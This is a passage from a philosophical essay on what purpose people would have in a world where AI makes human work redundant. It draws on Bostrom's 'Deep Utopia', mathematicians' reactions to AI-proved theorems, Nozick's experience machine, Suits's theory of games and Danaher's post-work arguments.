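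Many mathematicians were distressed. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who in 2022 won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, he cried so hard that he woke his daughter. *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), a post on a mathematics blog, describes a doctoral student who had been stuck on one step of a proof. ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was.

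Before these results, mathematicians could not have a theorem without the work of proving it, so they did not have to decide how much they wanted each. Tao (2026), another Fields medallist, wrote on Mastodon that his profession had long kept up a "polite fiction" by presenting solving problems as its goal and playing down the childlike curiosity that draws many mathematicians to the subject. This did no harm while people needed the curiosity to solve the problems. An AI aimed straight at a problem can solve it, he wrote, "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". Bostrom hoped that imagining a solved world would separate goods that normally come together, and AI has begun to separate them in practice in mathematics.

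Mathematicians disagree about which of these goods matters most. *Math, Beauty, and Ego* (A.T., 2026), an undergraduate's essay, suggests that people do mathematics as much for ego as for beauty, and that AI is separating the two. A beautiful proof is still beautiful if a machine finds it, but it no longer shows how clever the mathematician is. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) similarly argues that if mathematicians can't separate the worth of their work from producing results and showing ability, the problem may lie in how they have understood it.

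Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, gave Thompson a different reason for his tears. He cited a letter in which Archimedes wrote that later discoverers would add theorems he had not found. Strogatz feels as if the letter was addressed to people like him. He values belonging to a group that has worked on the same questions for more than two thousand years and passes on the unfinished ones. A machine that answers hundreds of them in one day leaves less to pass on. Strogatz could feel the same about problems he never expected to solve, so it would be unfair to call this hurt pride.

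A more hopeful view is that the real aim of mathematics was always understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding rather than theorems by themselves. On this view, plenty of human work remains. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, and Pagel says that no human has read it. Mathematicians also collect elliptic curves, a kind of equation, that have unusually rich sets of solutions. Xena reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist like Thurston, complained that two new curves came with only their equations, while an earlier record-holder had come with a geometric explanation.

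People might still find this work less motivating than making the discovery. Before AI could do any of it, Bessis announced his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and left the proof for some young mathematician to write up. Nobody did. The theorem still needed a proper explanation, but Bessis thinks he had "killed the incentive" for anyone else by claiming the result first.

People react differently, and some have mixed feelings. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, responded when an OpenAI model proved a conjecture she had been working towards for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". But she also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and imagined that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people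 with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out.

The broadest evidence comes from younger researchers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), 268 people replied, nearly 70% of them felt less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters were losing their drive to do research because AI was advancing so fast. The last figure is less certain, because Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* gives 76.3% as the share who expect more difficulty finding an academic post.

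A student who fears there will be no jobs faces the ordinary problem of shallow redundancy, while a student who could have a job for life but no longer sees the point of proving things faces the problem that interests Bostrom. The survey can't cleanly separate the two, and career worries clearly account for some of the distress. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents who used AI in their research disliked using it. About 17% of all respondents nevertheless paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, which DeepTech attributes mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. People who feel strongly about AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

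### Why some activities survive

A chess game between two people is still theirs to win, whatever computers have done elsewhere. In mathematics and decompilation, a machine can take the work away by doing it first, since only one person or machine can be the first to prove a theorem and a video game needs decompiling only once. Some mathematicians have joined the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members, Xena explains, agree not to publish AI-generated work and can choose to avoid AI in their research altogether. They can keep AI out of their own proofs, much as chess organisers keep it out of tournaments, but they can't stop a company from solving a problem before they do.

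It also matters whether people can tell who did the work. Spectators at a chess tournament can see two people playing. On decomp.dev, progress could come from months of patient effort or from one person's AI subscription, so contributors lost a reason to admire each other. This problem might be easier to fix, for example with smaller groups whose members know and trust one another.

So activities seem most likely to survive if part of their point is that people do them, if there is always more to do, and if others can recognise the effort. Running, singing in a choir and playing cards do well by this standard. Research does badly as long as its main reward is being first, though studying for the sake of understanding might do better. This conclusion is based on only three cases, two of them just months old. Chess players have had almost thirty years to adjust to computers, and mathematicians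 may feel quite differently by 2056.

All three cases are also far from a solved world. They make it look worse in some ways, since nobody there would lose a salary because a machine proved their theorem, and a child who grew up there would not have spent ten years training to prove it. But they also make it look better, because mathematicians can still hope to be useful by explaining what the machines have found. In a solved world, the machines would explain it better or install the understanding in people's minds overnight.

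Chess is only partly reassuring, because most players also have jobs, mortgages and children, and they have never relied on the game to structure their whole lives. The few professionals who do organise their lives around it also depend on it for a living.

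## Pleasure and the power to redesign one's own mind

In a plastic world, people would have what Bostrom calls autopotency, the power to modify themselves and their own mental states directly. A mathematician who grieves over what AI has done to the subject can't simply decide to feel better, but with autopotency they could switch the grief off. Chace points out that people could escape despair about their redundancy in this way.

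Utopians could change much more than their mood. They could make themselves want to get up early, acquire an ear for music, or edit their memories. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander imagines a utopian who spends a century as Napoleon with only a vague memory of having been anyone else. Technology could even supply the feeling that life has meaning. Alexander notes that people often describe an MDMA trip as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and he thinks utopians could easily produce such feelings.

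The imagined methods start with better drugs. Cuthbertson mentions brain implants that could simulate pleasure or satisfaction while the person lies still. The most thorough method would probably be to copy a mind onto a computer, because anyone could then change it by rewriting the software.

### What a cure for boredom leaves unsolved

Autopotency would solve the loss of purpose only if that loss were just a bad feeling. Suppose a man spends his days staring at a wall, hates it, and takes a pill that makes him love it. Ending his suffering is a real improvement, but his friends might still say he was right to hate it. Alexander worries that people in utopia could feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible".

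Autopotency would also make it harder to tell whether a life was going well. If you are miserable in your job, that is some evidence you should leave it. People who can set their own mood lose this evidence, because they can feel equally content in a good life and a poor one. They also have to decide what to want, with only their present wants to guide them. An ambitious person might choose to become more ambitious, while a placid one might remove what little ambition they had.

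Bostrom's answer has five parts, which Cuthbertson reports that he calls "five rings of defence":

1. **Pleasure:** life could feel far better than it does now.
2. **Experience texture:** people could take pleasure in something worth their attention, such as beauty or truth.
3. **Autotelic activity:** people could do things for their own sake.
4. **Artificial purpose:** people could set themselves goals in order to have something to strive for, as golfers do.
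5. **Sociocultural entanglement:** other people and shared traditions could give someone reasons to do things in person.

Pleasure and experience texture don't require anyone to achieve anything, so a solved world could have both even if all human effort were pointless.

### The case for pleasure

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting and trite" but might still be the single most important thing in utopia. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture a junkie on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. That picture is bad mostly because the junkie is ill, will feel terrible tomorrow and may have children who need looking after, rather than because of the pleasure. Pleasure from a safe technology, in a world where nobody needed looking after, would have none of these problems.

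Wireheading is the direct stimulation of pleasure in the brain. Alexander treats a safe form of it as the worst case in a deep utopia, since anyone who could think of nothing better to do could still live in bliss forever. The bliss needn't be monotonous either. He imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy you felt at the birth of your first child with Einstein's excitement at first glimpsing relativity, then an afternoon walk that feels entirely different.

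People often object that such pleasure is too easy. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replies that there is nothing base about getting things quickly, citing emergency medical care and a meal when you are very hungry. This seems right, though wireheading could still be a poor way to live for reasons other than its speed.

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that much depends on pleasure, even if it is not the only good. Whether the world seems bleak or full of delightful quirks often depends just on the observer's mood. Most people would agree that curing someone's suicidal depression improves their emotional capacities, but Bostrom admits that it is much harder to say what would count as an improvement in someone who is already well.

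He put the case more lyrically in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), written as a letter to present-day humans from one of their possible future selves. The future self asks readers to recall the best moment of their lives, then says that moment is no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun.

### David Pearce and gradients of bliss

Constant bliss poses a practical problem because feelings guide what we do. If you felt perfect whatever happened, you might leave your hand on a hot stove or fail to notice that a friend was upset. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use technology to abolish suffering, has an answer. Alexander recognised him as one of the thinly disguised characters at the lectures in *Deep Utopia*.

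Pearce thinks the difference between feeling better and feeling worse is what guides us, so even the low end of the scale doesn't have to hurt. Suppose your feelings now range from −10 to +10, and engineers could shift that range to run from +50 to +70. Burning your hand would take you down to +50, and you would pull it away because +60 is better. Bostrom cites Pearce's suggestion that gradients of pleasure could guide other kinds of minds as the scale from pain to pleasure guides us. Bostrom thinks present-day humans might become manic if they stayed that happy for long.

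The scheme might preserve our behaviour without preserving everything we care about in our emotions. On the shifted scale, someone whose best friend has just died feels better than anyone today feels on their wedding day. They might cancel their plans, comfort the family and speak at the funeral, but it's not clear that they would be grieving. Bostrom has some reason to share this worry, because he defines emotional capacity as the ability both to enjoy life and to respond to it with "appropriate affect". The person he imagines at the start of enhancement can still be upset and angry when there is good reason. By his definition, a change that made people happier could leave their emotional capacities worse. The letter from utopia includes a similar warning, that all emotions have a function and that "fools will build fools' paradises".

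### Adding beauty, truth and goodness

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for an enormously long time. Kraut (2024) discusses the claim that after enough thousands of years, its life would contain more well-being than the best human life of normal length. If well-being is just pleasure added up over time, the claim must be true. Many people find it hard to believe, and one explanation is that the oyster has almost nothing in its mind besides this pleasure.

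The oyster lacks what Bostrom calls experience texture. People in utopia could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. He compares this to traditional ideas of heaven, in which the blessed contemplate God's perfect goodness and feel love and happiness as a result. Unlike their happiness, a wirehead's pleasure needn't be a response to anything.

Enhanced minds could also find more to enjoy. Chace quotes Bostrom's remark that with enough aesthetic appreciation "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks", while without it we are like "the patrol dogs at the Louvre". Alexander suggests giving everyone the critical refinement of the literary critic Harold Bloom, then enhancing minds further so they could enjoy art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

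Part of Bostrom's argument that such experiences exist is that beings with much greater capacities could live in vastly more ways than we can, so it would be surprising if all the best ones were among ours. He compares us to a tribe in a deep, narrow valley that has never seen the plains and the sea beyond the ridge. The argument makes it likely that better ways of living exist, but it gives no method for finding them, and the larger range presumably contains worse lives too, as Bostrom accepts.

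Texture partly answers the worry about unwarranted contentment. Two people might listen to the same string quartet with the same delight, one because her hearing and musical understanding have been improved, and the other because of a pill that makes any sound seem wonderful. Only the first could tell a good quartet from a bad one. Her delight depends on the music, so we can say it is warranted.

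Hammerton reports that Bostrom thinks lives full of "heartrending beauty" might compensate for a shortage of meaning. But Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of good against another, and that without such an explanation we can't tell whether the beauty would make up for the missing meaning.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to a life of engineered bliss comes from Nozick (1974), who asked readers in *The Experience Machine* to imagine a device that could give them any experience they wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next experiences. According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person who lives it, so plugging in is best for you,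 at least if the machine gives you more pleasure. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that other things matter to them.

Nozick suggested three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In 1989 Nozick added the example of a man who is proud of his art and his family, and never discovers that his friends snicker at his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would want a life like that for our children, however happy it felt.

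Nozick's experience machine is different from wireheading, although people often treat them as the same. A wirehead can know exactly where her pleasure comes from and doesn't have to believe anything false, so the example of the deceived husband doesn't apply to her, although Nozick's complaint about the blob probably does. Experience texture avoids more of his objections, since a person who enjoys a real forest with sharper senses is in closer contact with reality than we are. But that person might only look, and Nozick wanted people to act as well.

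Nozick imagined two other machines that resemble Bostrom's world more closely than the tank does. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, which is roughly what autopotency would allow. A result machine would produce any result in the world that you could have produced yourself, as AI would in deep redundancy. Nozick found it disturbing that these machines would live our lives for us. His objection therefore applies even without illusion, and to answer it Bostrom needs the activities and purposes in the rest of his list as well as real pleasures.

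### How much the refusals prove

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants refused the machine in one study, and 71% did in another that used a shorter version of the story. These majorities don't prove that contact with reality is good for us, because most people could be wrong. The better argument is that if so many people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation is that it is valuable.

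Some refusals have other explanations. In the study where 84% refused, about a third of the refusers had rejected part of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. Their answers are unreliable, but even if we discard them and assume that everyone who didn't refuse accepted the offer, refusers still outnumber accepters by more than three to one.

Status quo bias, the irrational preference for things to stay as they are, is a more serious problem. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that it best explains why people choose reality. One way to test this is to reverse the story. In the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi's version, described in Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?*, you are told that you are already in an experience machine and have no idea what reality is like. You can leave,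 or you can forget what you were told and stay. People are more willing to stay in the machine than to enter it, which they wouldn't be if they cared only about being in touch with reality.

In the reversed story, though, someone who leaves the machine also loses everyone they know, or seem to know, and reluctance to do that isn't obviously a bias. The reversal shows that people care about their existing lives as well as about reality. It gives little support to hedonism, since people who wanted only pleasure would also accept Nozick's original offer. Answers may also change as the machine becomes easier to picture. The New Statesman (2025) observes that, as virtual reality gets more realistic, it is no longer fanciful to imagine being lost in a simulated world.

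### Would approval afterwards count as evidence?

Bostrom also replies that people who reject engineered bliss have never tried it. He told Clearer Thinking that critics "might easily change their mind" if they could sample the pleasures available at technological maturity. "Letter from Utopia" similarly promises that anyone who visited utopia for a day would call it home from then on.

They probably would, but their approval may not show much. Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people are more likely to approve of good changes than of bad ones. Suppose 90% of people approve of a good change after undergoing it, compared with 30% for a bad one. One person's approval then triples the odds that the change was good. But if a treatment makes 99% of people approve whether the change was good or bad, their approval is no evidence that it was good. A technology that can adjust what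 people value could easily have this effect, as with the man who learned to love his wall and would recommend the pill to everyone.

Bostrom accepted part of this point in 2008. He considered the theory that something is valuable for you if you would value it when perfectly rational, well informed and acquainted with it. Even on that theory, he wrote, the approval of the best-placed judges doesn't prove that a thing is valuable, because even they don't fully meet these conditions. He also noticed a selection effect. People with great abilities often want even greater ones, but they may have developed their abilities because they wanted them so much.

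Still, it would be unreasonable to ignore everyone who has changed. Bostrom points out that children can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Puberty alters what people want as well as what they know, yet we don't conclude that adults are deluded about love. One reason to trust them is that their judgments vary. Some regret falling in love, and most can tell a good relationship from a bad one.

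A fairer trial of bliss would alter people's judgement as little as possible, then return them to normal and ask what they thought. Even then, they might crave another dose without thinking it worthwhile, or underrate the experience because their memory of it had faded. But our present reluctance isn't neutral either, since evolution and scarcity shaped it. A trial could therefore correct mistakes about how good such a life would feel. It couldn't settle the dispute with Nozick, who called happiness "undeniably wonderful" and denied only that it was enough.

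### The space heater that might refuse

Bostrom takes the question of consent to an absurd extreme in one of the stories in *Deep Utopia*. The world's richest man dies and leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his cheap space heater, which he says improved his life while the people around him were ungracious. The trustees, with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on an object with no preferences, decide to give it an AI. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review, the heater gradually becomes superintelligent and perhaps divine. A character then asks what the trustees should have done if, early on, the heater had asked them to disconnect the AI so that it could remain a space heater.

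The original heater has nothing to gain or lose. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that a squeaky wheel "would benefit" from oil only metaphorically, and the same is true of a heater. Once the heater can object, the trustees have its wishes to consider, but the being who has those wishes exists only because of the AI. Disconnecting the AI would therefore be more like helping someone to die than like leaving them alone. If the heater asked only to stay as it was, with no further upgrades, as a human who declines enhancement does, the trustees would have much less reason to refuse.

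A barely improved heater may not understand what it is turning down, but that alone doesn't justify overruling it. We send reluctant children to school for that reason, but a superintelligence could say the same about any human adult, and then nobody would have a right to refuse enhancement. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists, who favour human enhancement, as believing that individuals should have broad discretion over which technologies they use on themselves. That discretion should include the choice to use none.

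Refusing enhancement can also be better for the person who refuses. Bostrom gives the example of Mr. Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never act against her deepest wishes, and she wants him to stay human. Enhancement might make him healthier and cleverer and still be bad for him overall. Bostrom thinks this is a special case, since most people could keep their commitments after enhancement, often better than before.

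### Staying the same person

Bloggs would have another reason to refuse if the change would destroy him. Even if the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life, Bloggs gains nothing from a process that replaces his memories, goals and personality with Haydn's. Somebody enjoys the better life, but it isn't Bloggs. Bostrom thinks enhancement can avoid this, and he says that the case for survival is strongest under seven conditions:

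- The changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- They happen gradually, over a long period.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The person can still use their old capacities from time to time.
- They keep their memories and many of their basic desires.
- They keep many of their relationships.
- The change fits their life story and their idea of who they are.

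He doesn't think all seven are necessary. Growing up changes a baby enormously, yet we don't regard it as a misfortune. He argues that if a standard of identity is so strict that no one could survive enhancement, then no one survives childhood by that standard either. But an adult has projects and convictions that a baby lacks, and so has more to lose. An adult who cares about justice, for example, has a reason to refuse a treatment that would end that concern.

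Free choice at each step is also weaker protection than it seems, because each step can change the person who makes the next choice. Suppose a climber turns down her fear a little so that she can enjoy harder routes. Feeling calmer, she sees no point in the frustration of failing and removes that too. She is now content whether or not she reaches the top, so she decides to stay at home, where she can be just as content. She chose every change freely and regretted none of them, but she would have refused the whole package if someone had offered it at the start.

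## Purpose from games, promises and traditions

Someone in a solved world could feel wonderful and admire beautiful things all day without doing anything. The rest of Bostrom's five defences would give people something to do.

The simplest option is autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake. Machines can't make dancing in the kitchen redundant, because the dancer isn't after a result that a machine could deliver. But this kind of dancing isn't very demanding, and many of the activities that stretch people need a goal. You can't practise putting, for example, without a hole to aim at. An artificial purpose supplies the goal. Nobody needs to stand on top of Everest, but deciding to climb it may give people years of training and planning.

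### Suits and the Grasshopper

The philosopher Bernard Suits developed a theory of such goals in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue that defends its hero, the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer and dies in the winter. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), an essay on the book, quotes his argument that prudent people aim to make prudence unnecessary. They give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must, and they try to reduce these sacrifices to zero. If they succeeded, nobody would have any reason to work.

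Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts ("lusory" comes from the Latin for "game"):

- **Prelusory goal:** a state of affairs that you can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
- **Lusory means:** the ways of reaching the goal that the rules allow.
- **Constitutive rules:** rules that forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole.
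- **Lusory attitude:** the players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

The lusory attitude separates games from other activities with inconvenient rules. A builder who obeys a ban on asbestos also gives up an efficient material, but she does it to protect people's lungs and would welcome a safe material that worked as well.

Winning a game is different from achieving its prelusory goal, because nobody can win a game without playing it. Suits points out that a card player who cheats to get the pot has changed his aim from winning to getting money. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, cites a talk in which Suits imagined a football team that slaughters its opponents so that it can carry the ball over the line whenever it likes. The team is no longer playing football when it does this.

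In Suits's utopia, machines meet every need. People eventually tire of travelling, talking and lying on beaches, and turn to games. Some of these games were their ancestors' jobs, such as building houses by hand, which they now do for the challenge, or doing scientific research that the machines could do. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher calls such activities "games by default", because they become games only when nobody needs their results. Chess and golf, by contrast, were designed as games.

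Danaher's post replies to the philosopher Christopher Yorke, who thinks we can't really imagine what Suits's utopians would play. Suits wanted people to start designing games for utopia now, to protect its inhabitants from boredom, but he didn't describe any. Yorke argues that most familiar kinds of game would fail to prevent boredom. Noughts and crosses is dull once you know how never to lose, snakes and ladders gives players nothing to decide, and even chess might bore people with endless time to study it.

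Danaher answers that a game can be fun while people are still working it out, and that they could then move on to another. He adds that a machine's solution to a game may be far too complicated for a person to use, which is roughly the case in chess today. People who enhanced their minds might be able to use such solutions, but they could also play harder games.

### Building the limits into the goal

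Bostrom uses golf to explain how an artificial purpose could survive in a world full of technological shortcuts. If your goal is to get a ball into eighteen holes, a machine can quickly do it for you. If you add that a golf club has to propel the ball, a robot can swing the club. So the goal has to be to hit the ball round the course yourself, which no machine can do for you. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people in utopia would have to "bake into the goal" a limited set of permissible means.

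Golf in a plastic world would need more limits than today's golf clubs set. You might install a champion's swing in your brain overnight and still hit every shot yourself. Golfers would have to agree whether that counted as cheating. They might ban it, or all install the swing and build a course that was hard even for champions. Hammerton reports that Bostrom suggests AI could design challenges to suit people's enhanced abilities.

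The goal would still be easy to abandon. A golfer stuck in a bunker today can walk off the course, but will probably feel bad about it. With autopotency, he could remove both the wish to finish and the regret. In *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, Danaher considers a similar worry from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that we can always step back from what we are doing and ask whether it is worthwhile. In a simulated world with no physical constraints, we could also renegotiate all of it. Danaher replies that, for now at least, our bodies tie us to the physical world. This holds for present-day virtual reality, but not for a plastic world, where people could also change their bodies.

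Danaher also suggests that some moral constraints would hold however people chose to live. This seems a better answer. If the golfer's partner has been looking forward to the match all week, the golfer has a reason to finish that doesn't depend on how much he still wants to play.

### Reasons that come from other people

Bostrom calls a purpose natural if it doesn't exist merely because someone made up a goal. He thinks a solved world would have some natural purposes, and he illustrates them with two people, A and B:

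1. A wants B to have what B wants.
2. B wants A to do a certain thing personally.
3. So A can get what A wants only by doing that thing.

A machine can't do this in A's place, however capable it is. Sending a robot that looked exactly like A wouldn't work either, even if B never found out, because A wants B's wish to come true, not just for B to think it has. In a plastic world, A might persuade B to take a pill that removes the wish. B would then feel no disappointment, but A wouldn't have granted the wish, just as you don't repay a debt by making the lender forget it.

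Bostrom admits that the case is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. Greenberg suggested a wedding speech as an example. If a friend asks you to speak and you read out something that an AI wrote with no effort from you, she may be disappointed even if the speech is excellent, because she wanted to hear what you had to say about her.

Gifts work in a similar way. Cuthbertson mentions making a present by hand to express a particular feeling for someone, and cites a child's drawing for their parents as an exception to the rule that AI could do everything better. Parents want the picture of a house on their fridge because their daughter drew it, even though they could already find a much better one.

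Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the more plausible remaining sources of purpose. He said that if a robot secretly replaced a parent and did the job better, the family might still lose something valuable, the continuing relationship between those particular people. That would give a father a reason to stay in his daughter's life, but not to cut her hair or teach her to swim if a machine would do it better and she doesn't mind who does.

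Traditions can likewise require people to take part themselves. Bostrom says that, for at least certain types of tradition, a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept the tradition going. Alexander observes that nobody can build a robot to go to church for them at Easter or fast for them on Yom Kippur. An atheist might honour her ancestors instead. If her grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a machine could store every detail of the grandmother's life, but only the descendants could fulfil that wish.

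Bostrom calls all these ties sociocultural entanglement. The Bayesian Investor review says that much of *Deep Utopia* is about how social interaction could provide enough purpose. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which the reviewer thinks is a stronger answer.

Entanglement has two limits as a source of purpose. The first is that some entanglements take up little time. Writing a wedding speech might take a weekend, and even a popular person is rarely asked to give one, though a marriage, a close friendship or a demanding religion could fill much more of a life. The second is that people have to keep wanting things from each other. Bostrom expects some people to find AI companions very compelling, and he isn't sure whether the common view that human company is better is more than a prejudice of older generations. If your friends all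 came to prefer AI companions, they would no longer ask you for things like wedding speeches.

### Values too quiet to notice now

Bostrom also thinks there may be reasons for action that we hardly notice now. He calls them quiet values and compares them to stars, which the sun hides during the day. Urgent tasks, such as preventing pain, fighting injustice and paying the bills, hide quiet values in the same way. If those tasks were taken care of, he told Clearer Thinking, "this richer canopy of subtler values would potentially come into view".

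Bostrom's examples include honouring ancestors, upholding traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. Many of these reasons are aesthetic in a broad sense. He points out that a thing's aesthetic significance often depends on who made it, why and how. If people treated their lives a little like artworks, they would often have to do things themselves, because the same result from a machine would have a different significance.

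We already act on some quiet values. Families go to great trouble to hold the funeral a dead parent asked for, even though the choice of hymns has no practical effect. People with more time would plausibly notice more reasons like this.

A sceptic could instead compare a life without worries to a completely silent room, where people start to hear a ringing that comes from their own ears. A man with nothing to worry about might spend all morning arranging the cutlery, and it would be hard to tell whether he had discovered a subtle value or lost his sense of proportion.

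Bostrom argues that it would be appropriate to give quiet values more weight, as our pupils widen at night to let in more light. But responding more to these values wouldn't strengthen the reasons they give us to act. People might have such reasons all day, and each could still be as slight as it is today.

Suits imagined his utopians going through a similar change, and he thought they were fooling themselves. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, the utopians begin to feel that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are merely games. They "delude themselves" into believing that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, then persuade others, and finally ban the computers. Everyone comes to regard carpentry and science as vital work, games go back to being pastimes, and the utopia ends.

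The utopians are deluded if they think that hand-built houses keep out more rain. But a man who prefers his crooked house because his sister built it hasn't made a mistake, and no computer could have given him what he values about it. He would still have no reason to stop his neighbours from using computers. The ban makes sense only if people want others to need their carpentry and know that nobody will while computers are in use.

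### Sport and religion when people know everything

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Success in weightlifting depends on biology and training, and he thinks the sport is exciting because we don't fully understand either. If a computer could read your genes, work out the perfect training programme for you and calculate exactly how much you could lift each year, only a few people with the best genes would have any chance of winning. They would compete to follow their programmes most perfectly. In Alexander's example, one lifter loses the gold medal to another because he missed a training session for his mother's funeral.

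He accepts that team games would be harder to predict. The computer might give the Boston Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning because it couldn't predict every gust of wind. But he also sees a problem if people have engineered or artificial bodies, because the richest player could buy the best body and officials would struggle to say what counted as an unfair advantage.

Equipment rules could probably solve much of this. Sailors already hold races in which every crew has the same kind of boat, and posthumans could compete in identical bodies. The rules would have to stop short of requiring identical minds, because then only chance would decide who won.

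Perfect prediction would harm championships more than ordinary sport. Most marathon runners already know they won't win, and they enter anyway. If a computer forecasts that you will be able to lift 140 kilograms after a year of training, you still have to train for a year, and you may still be proud of lifting it. You could also refuse to look at the forecast. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. Sports fans could avoid forecasts in the same way, as they already avoid hearing the score before they watch a recording.

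Alexander's doubts about religion are harder to answer. He imagines people intelligent enough to work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, they would have nothing to worship. If one is, and people know exactly what each act of worship achieves, he thinks going to church would be like doing their taxes. He also asks how people could pray without unmet needs, or confess if they could use technology to remove their sinfulness.

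The comparison with taxes seems unfair to believers. Many already feel certain that God exists, and that certainty doesn't make worship a chore for them. Prayer can also be thanks or praise, and people with no unmet needs would have plenty to be thankful for. But a proof of atheism would be a loss. People could still fast together because their great-grandparents did, and this might matter a lot to them, but someone who had fasted for God's sake would no longer have that reason.

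### Zones without rescue

Some people might feel that climbing Everest doesn't count unless they could die. In a solved world, tiny robots could save anyone who fell. Alexander reports that Bostrom suggests, almost in passing, zones where utopia is suspended, so that no robots come and people can really die. Alexander appreciated only the sentences about these zones in *Deep Utopia* without reservation, but he complains that Bostrom doesn't develop the idea.

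Alexander then imagines a climber who enters such a zone, falls into a crevasse and, as she is dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants someone to save her. He thinks people would need to agree on an arrangement beforehand, perhaps a safe word. He also asks whether the law should allow zones with no safe word, and calls this a tough question.

A safe word that always worked would remove most of the danger. The climber could die only if she was killed before she could speak, or if she chose not to say it. Without a safe word, the danger is real, but the people outside have to listen to her beg and leave the robots switched off. She agreed to this in advance, but we don't usually hold people to a promise to die, and she probably understands dying in a crevasse better once she is in one than she did at the gate.

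A compromise would be to make rescue possible but unreliable, as it is on mountains today. Climbers can call for help that may come too late, and nobody thinks their climbs are fake. In the zone, human volunteers could go out with ropes and stretchers. This would give them work that mattered, since the climber would die if they didn't reach her. But everyone would know that somebody could switch on the robots, and if the climber died, her parents would blame the people who had decided not to use them.

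Alexander extends the idea to people who regret knowing whether God exists, who could have the knowledge erased and their intelligence reduced so that they didn't work it out again. Others could farm like the Amish and go hungry if the corn failed. He suggests that politics might be another source of purpose, since somebody would have to decide what to allow in these places. A superintelligence could presumably draft better rules than any parliament, but if people want to govern themselves, it can't do that for them, just as it can't play golf for them.

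### Danaher's defence of trivial games

Danaher is less worried than Bostrom about people having nothing to do but play. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he considers two futures. In a cyborg utopia, people would merge with machines to keep up with them. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still demand a life of work. Vector's review of the book adds that he sees the cyborg utopia as a threat to a universal basic income. He prefers a virtual utopia, and writes that "the arc of human history bends towards the utopia of games".

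Danaher makes a similar case in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019). He adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game is trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. What happens inside the game can still be completely real, because players make friends, develop skills and feel pain and joy. In his later chapter on virtual reality, he points out that actors and sports stars spend much of their lives in invented settings under arbitrary rules, and few people would say that this makes their lives meaningless.

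One of Danaher's arguments is that a master carpenter or chess player flourishes by getting very good at a craft they love for its own sake, and that the need to earn money can get in the way. A carpenter with rent to pay may have to use a cheap joint, when she could spend a month on a better one if she had no customers. Danaher accepts that players might still chase fame and status, but thinks removing economic pressure would be an improvement.

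Danaher wrote in 2019 that basic income experiments suggested people invest in themselves and their families rather than become idle. The large American cash trial has since weakened this claim, because its recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure. But Danaher also argues, following the philosopher Brian O'Connor, that idleness needn't be a vice, because people who don't have to please an employer or a client are freer to live by their own reasons.

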